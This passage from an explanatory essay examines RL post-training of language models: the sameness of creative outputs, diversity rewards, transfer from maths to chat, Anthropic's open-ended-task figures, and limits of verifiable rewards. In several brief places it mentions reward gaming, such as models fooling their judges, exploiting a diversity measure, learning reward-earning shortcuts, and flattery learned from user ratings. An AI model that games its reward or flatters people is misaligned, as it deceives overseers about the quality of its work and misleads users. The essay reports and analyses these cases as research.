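*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Answers to one request share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even when the ideas differ. The researchers found that pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request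 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

They then had a model label the comparison in each metaphor without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, so one idea was dominant and many others were rare. Time was also among the least varied of 12 topics.

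We still lack a comparison with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and discarded the results. The models clearly repeat themselves, but nobody yet knows how much more than people do. Neither study shows that RL is the cause. Similar training texts could produce the same pattern, and so could training one model on another's answers, as RLVRR does with GPT-4o-mini's.

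### Readers who disagree

Variety matters more when readers have different tastes. *Artificial Hivemind* also reports a survey in which 25 people rated each of 750 answers, and each of 500 pairs of answers received 25 judgements. People often disagreed about which answer was better. Scores from reward models and model judges matched people's average ratings less closely when people disagreed or the answers were of similar quality.

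Part of that drop is expected. When all the answers have similar ratings, small errors can change their order, so the correlation falls even if the judge is just as accurate. But RL on creative writing has to work with such answers, because a capable model's attempts at one story are often about equally good.

Suppose there are three kinds of story, and each is worth 1 to a different third of readers and 0.2 to everyone else. Any one story is then worth about 0.47 on average. A reader who chooses from three stories of the same kind still gets about 0.47 on average, but a reader who chooses from three different kinds gets 1. A reward that scores each story separately gives both sets the same total.

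### Rewarding variety or asking for it

A developer can reward variety as well as quality, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* does. In a simple version, a story's reward would be its quality score multiplied by the fraction of the other attempts in its group that are of a different kind. Suppose six of eight attempts are about a lonely lighthouse keeper and each scores 8 for quality, while the other two differ from the keeper stories and from each other and each score 7. Each keeper story differs from two of the other seven attempts, so its reward is 8 × 2/7, or about 2.3. Each of the two unusual stories differs from all seven, so its reward is 7. As keeper stories become rarer, their reward rises, so training tends towards a mixture.

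The risk is that this reward also favors nonsense, which differs from the other stories too. An incoherent story with a quality of 3 would earn 3 in that group, more than a competent story about the keeper. The reward also needs a way to judge which stories are different, and the model can learn to exploit that too. Embeddings would be a poor choice, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that their similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea. A model could raise its reward by telling the same story in different words.

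Changing the request takes much less work than retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings across the 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images and one that asked it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among answers whose idea the labelling model could identify, the most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers with no identifiable idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of distinct ideas showed no statistically reliable increase. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were good.

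## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest

If training on proofs and programs also made a model better at planning holidays and advising patients, an effect researchers call transfer or generalisation, developers could train on tasks with reliable checks and avoid most of the trouble with judges and rubrics. In small models, RL on mathematics does improve answers to ordinary chat requests, but by much less than RL on chat requests does. Transfer is harder to assess in the largest models because their developers don't say what they trained them on.

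### What people expect

Karpathy doesn't think skill at checkable tasks reliably carries over to other tasks. He says that skill at a task nobody can check has to come from the "magic" of generalisation, "fingers crossed", or from "weaker means like imitation". He uses this to explain why models are overtaking experts in mathematics and code but lagging in creative and strategic work and in tasks that need context and common sense.

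The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (2026) reports that he later contrasted OpenAI's best coding model, which can restructure a whole codebase in an hour, with the voice mode of its free chatbot, which gets silly questions wrong. The contrast is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the voice mode runs on an older model.

According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the leading AI companies are betting that practice on millions of verifiable tasks will produce general problem-solving skills, such as the ability to make progress for weeks on a vague assignment despite errors. Patel considers this an open question and has doubts about the bet. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics* (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also has doubts.

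Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes the stronger claim that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". If that is right, skills that are hard to check are improving along with the rest, whatever the reason.

### Changing the requests and the reward separately

A model trained on maths usually differs from one trained on chat in both the requests it was given and the way its answers were scored. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) changed one at a time. They used PPO to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only learned to predict text, on 5,000 requests each. The requests were competition maths problems, general questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering) or open-ended chat requests. The reward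 came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model that never saw the answer key.

| Training requests | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| General questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
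| General questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 contains competition math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming exercises. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test chat. Their scores are the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to those of a fixed baseline model, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for answer length.

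Training on maths with an answer check raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, while training on chat raised it by 56.9. Maths training therefore achieved about 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval, and about 71% on Arena-Hard. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8B model, the shares were 43% and 59%.

That is a lot of transfer, but the low starting point probably exaggerates it. A model that has only learned to predict text often doesn't behave like an assistant, so almost any training that rewards finished answers should help. The first 30 points on AlpacaEval seem easy to gain, since training on just 1,000 chat requests brought the score to 34.8, about the same as training on 5,000 maths problems or general questions with an answer check.

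Further gains needed chat-like requests and a reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained with an answer check on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3, while the score rose from 34.8 to 46.4 with 3,000 chat requests and to 61.2 with 5,000. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the additional requests. Still, the two results suggest that training on checkable questions alone stops improving chat performance fairly early.

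The choice of reward mattered more for requests that could have several good answers. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval for maths problems and 12.7 for general questions.

Skill carried over almost completely in the other direction, from chat to maths. The chat-trained model nearly matched the maths-trained one on MATH500, although nobody had checked its answers against a key during training. The maths-trained model did slightly better on the AIME, scoring 14.3% against 11.7%. Perhaps such short training mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, and many kinds of practice can do that. This would explain why the maths score hardly changed after the first 1,000 chat requests. It would also make the experiment a poor guide to the long training runs that produce the strongest models.

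The chat-trained model also had an advantage because its test resembled its training. A reward model scored its answers in training, and another model scored them in the test. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the maths-trained model on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. Training also lasted only 60 steps, whereas the chatbots that learned to fool their judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment trained for up to 1,200.

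The order of training matters too. Yin and colleagues got their highest MATH500 score for a 4B model, 83.2, by training on maths first and chat second. Training on maths after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

OpenAI may have had the opposite problem with its o3 model. The Information reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* (2025), citing two people involved, that an early version's gains "largely vanished" when the company turned it into a chatbot. Their account doesn't identify which stage of the conversion caused the loss, so it leaves open whether chat training weakens reasoning in large models.

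### Thinking before writing an email

Models trained on mathematics learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that this habit carries over poorly to other tasks that benefit from forethought, such as outlining an essay or planning meals. On three chat tests and one of creative writing, reasoning models specialised in maths scored 10 to 25 points lower on average than the team's own models.

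Other groups had made those maths models with different data and methods, and some of the models had learned largely by imitating a stronger model's reasoning instead of by RL. The gap therefore can't show what RL on maths does on its own. The gap is also between maths models and models trained specifically for chat, so it can't show whether the maths training helped a little or did harm.

In other, better-controlled experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues trained pairs of models on about 7,500 real chat requests with a reward model, and let only one model in each pair reason before answering. Reasoning raised the average score on the three chat tests from 35.8 to 44.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.8 to 39.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The effect on creative writing was smaller and less consistent. Among the four pairs that had first learned from example answers, the reasoning model scored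 between 0.7 and 4.8 points higher in three and 3.3 points lower in the other.

So reasoning helps with open-ended requests if the model practises it on such requests. This partly supports both Karpathy and the companies. The technique is useful outside mathematics, but a model that has practised it only on mathematics apparently doesn't learn what a good email needs. The trained Llama model developed habits such as listing the constraints in a request and revising a plan several times, which would also be useful for an itinerary.

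### What a model learns from a checkable task

Transfer depends on whether the model has learned a general method or a shortcut that earns the reward. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) examined this with two puzzles whose answers a program can fully check. One is activity scheduling, which usually means fitting as many activities as possible into a day without overlaps. Training with several different rewards raised scores, but often by strengthening superficial rules of thumb.

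Suppose a model has to fit as many activities as possible into a day and learns to choose the shortest first. If a museum visit runs from 10 to 12, a concert runs from 12 to 2 and a half-hour talk starts at 11:45, the model picks the talk, which overlaps with both of the others, and ends up with one activity instead of two. A method that always works is to pick the activity that finishes earliest, then keep adding the earliest-finishing one that still fits. But on puzzles where the shortcut usually succeeds, both methods would earn nearly the same reward. A model that relied on the shortcut would have learned little that carries over, even to a slightly different timetable.

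Some checkable domains also transfer better than others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) trained models on one checkable domain at a time and found that the effect on the other domains varied sharply depending on which one was used. A model can learn a domain easily and still gain little that is useful elsewhere. The paper proposes a training schedule that favours domains where an update also improves the others. But it measures that improvement on tasks with automatic checks, so a developer can't use the schedule to find which domain would most improve a model's advice or fiction.

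A way of working seems most likely to carry over. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a much larger model than those in the experiments above, on 363 long tasks that required several tools. None involved software, yet the model improved on SWE-Bench Pro. Comparing its attempts before and after training showed that it had become better at working out the goal, keeping to it, keeping track of the situation and checking its work. All of these skills would also help with planning a trip. However, the paper says that it hasn't established the cause, and SWE-Bench Pro is itself a checkable test with many faulty tasks. The result makes the companies' bet more plausible but doesn't test it on open-ended tasks.

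Trip.com's planner came closer to such a test. Training it with rules-only GRPO on minimal requests also slightly improved its plans for free-text requests, but both kinds of request were for itineraries, so the improvement carried over only between similar tasks.

### Anthropic's evidence on open-ended work

The experiments above mostly used small models, while Anthropic's figures come from its own staff's daily work with some of the strongest models of 2026. On the most open-ended tasks that employees gave Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

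Anthropic calls a task open-ended when it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Its example is a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The request was vague, but the result was easy to check by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. In that respect, the task is more like a hard proof than a short story. Another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time.

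A second test is closer to pure judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A Claude model that could see how the session had ended then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the proposal better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from about five months later.

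The 64% figure doesn't mean that Mythos has better judgement than the researchers, because the human had made a mistake at every one of those moments. At 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because it compares two models on the same moments. But it amounts to about 17 cases, and a judge from the same model family might tend to prefer the same next steps as the newer model.

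In another project, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, so the agents could measure their progress as they worked. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

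It is hard to say whether all these skills have followed "the same curve". On a task with a fixed goal, making a small training program run faster, Anthropic's models went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and there is no obvious way to compare that with a rise from 51% to 64%. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing goals, and it accepts that the judgement of a great researcher might not come from more computing power and data. Its figures show that performance on vaguely described technical work is improving quickly, but they contain little about work whose result remains a matter of taste.

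### Transfer or training that nobody has described

Even steady improvement at a task like writing fiction wouldn't show that skill had carried over from mathematics, because the developer might have trained the model on fiction with a judge or a rubric. Outsiders usually can't find out whether it did. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a 2026 newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of GPT-5.6 as undisclosed. Another issue, *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, says the same of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

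Companies train on more than checkable tasks. OpenAI, for example, has used ChatGPT users' ratings as a reward. In its description of GPT-5, OpenAI says that the training data included material from users and human trainers, and that the reasoning models learned to reason through RL. Measuring transfer in a model of that size would require training two copies that differed only in whether they had practised open-ended tasks, as Yin and colleagues did with small models. No company is known to have published such a comparison for its best models.

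The most discussed example of undisclosed training is OpenAI's "universal verifier". On 4 August 2025, three days before GPT-5 came out, the technology news site The Information published *Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon*, by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* (2025), which drew on The Information's reporting, described a system that automatically rates a model's answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. It added that OpenAI had used the system for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, and that Jerry Tworek, then a leading RL researcher at the company, had suggested that this kind of RL could be a basis for artificial general intelligence.

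In 2026, The Decoder called these reports rumours and said that nothing concrete had shipped. A company can use a verifier in training without selling it, so the lack of a product is only weak evidence against the reports. Tworek, who has since left OpenAI, argues in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that models have no good way to update what they know after a failure. This suggests that he doesn't consider general learning a solved problem.

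The reports also leave out what would make the verifier universal. Any model judge can score a story, but a universal verifier's scores would have to stay reliable through long training. The IMO result, if it did involve this verifier, is evidence only that it works for proofs. A comparable result for fiction would need to show that human readers preferred the trained model's stories and found them varied. OpenAI hasn't published such a result for this system.

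### Computer use

According to Patel, RL requires tasks that can be checked and that have what he calls grindability, meaning that a model can make thousands of attempts in parallel, each from exactly the same starting point. Programming has both properties. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project and ask each to add the same missing feature.

Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary applications and websites as a person would, for example to order something online or submit a tax return. He says that success at these tasks is clearly verifiable, yet progress has been much slower than in coding and maths. He thinks a major reason is that nobody can send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout at once, because Amazon would detect and block them.

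Even a shop that tolerated the agents would give poor training signals. Suppose eight agents try to buy the same second-hand lamp. The first to finish gets it and the other seven find it sold, though they may have done everything right. With a reward of 1 for the buyer and 0 for the rest, GRPO would give the successful attempt an advantage of +2.65 for being quick or lucky. Eight attempts at the same maths problem don't interfere with each other.

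Developers can build imitation websites and reset them after each attempt. Patel says this currently takes a lot of labour, but that models will soon program well enough to make the copies themselves, and he expects rapid progress after that. This prediction can be tested. If faithful copies become plentiful and models still struggle with real websites, something other than a lack of practice must be holding them back.

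For now, the case supports his argument only loosely. He gives no figures for the slow progress, and he mentions other possible causes, such as the scarcity of good visual training data and how much of a model's working memory video takes up (about a million tokens, or word fragments, per hour). Some of his examples are also harder to check than he suggests. A program can confirm that somebody submitted a tax return more easily than it can confirm that the return is correct. Another example, booking everything a person needs for a company event, is as ambiguous as planning a holiday.

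His argument is stronger for tasks that developers cannot reproduce for training, such as winning an election or building a business. These take months or years, and conditions have changed by the time anyone could try again, so nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times to find out which speech made the difference. The outcome is clear, as it is in a clinical trial, but the model gets too few attempts to learn from it by the usual methods.

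Patel therefore expects RL on checkable tasks to be a first stage, producing an agent competent enough to start real work, which would then learn on the job. In one version, an agent works with somebody for a week and gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. If it gets a thumbs-up, the developer trains the underlying model, without the week's experience in its memory, to match the predictions it made with that experience. This method, called on-policy self-distillation, gives feedback on every word and needs no automatic check.

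It still needs someone to decide which weeks went well. Patel's thumbs-up is the same kind of signal that contributed to ChatGPT's flattery, although a week of work gives a person more evidence to judge by than a single answer does.

### Scientific theories

Experiments can check scientific theories, but in a May 2026 essay, Patel uses the history of science to argue that deciding between theories can take decades or centuries for the most important ideas.

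Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543. The theory implies that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers didn't measure such a shift until 1838. Patel says that in the meantime the theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's old Earth-centred model and was no simpler. It correctly predicted that Venus would show phases like the Moon's, but so did Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. A verifier that scored theories on the observations available in 1543 would have given Copernicus no clear advantage, and perhaps a lower reward than Ptolemy. Astronomers accepted his theory long before 1838, using a kind of judgement that Patel thinks nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward.

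Rewarding a model for an answer that is quickly confirmed can also teach it the wrong lesson. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet must be pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had said. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, explained the orbit without it. A model rewarded for predicting Neptune would have learned to explain unexpected orbits with hidden planets, and so would have predicted Vulcan too.

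Other ideas look wrong for a long time before they turn out to be nearly right. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and better measurements only made the mismatch clearer. Almost a century later, scientists discovered that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights. Chlorine has roughly three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, so the average is about (3 × 35 + 37) ÷ 4 = 35.5. Patel concludes that science needs people who stubbornly pursue unpopular ideas. RL tends to do the opposite, because it makes answers that currently score slightly lower much rarer, as it did with the less favoured story about the lighthouse.

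This argument applies to great conceptual changes, but most research doesn't involve them. Anthropic points out that in AI such ideas arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Those steps give results within hours or days, so a model can practise them. Patel's examples make a strong case that nobody could directly reward a model for having the next idea like Copernicus's, but they don't rule out that a model could acquire the necessary judgement by imitating scientists or by transfer from smaller problems. Human scientists must have learned in a similar way, since Copernicus died in 1543, before his theory was confirmed.
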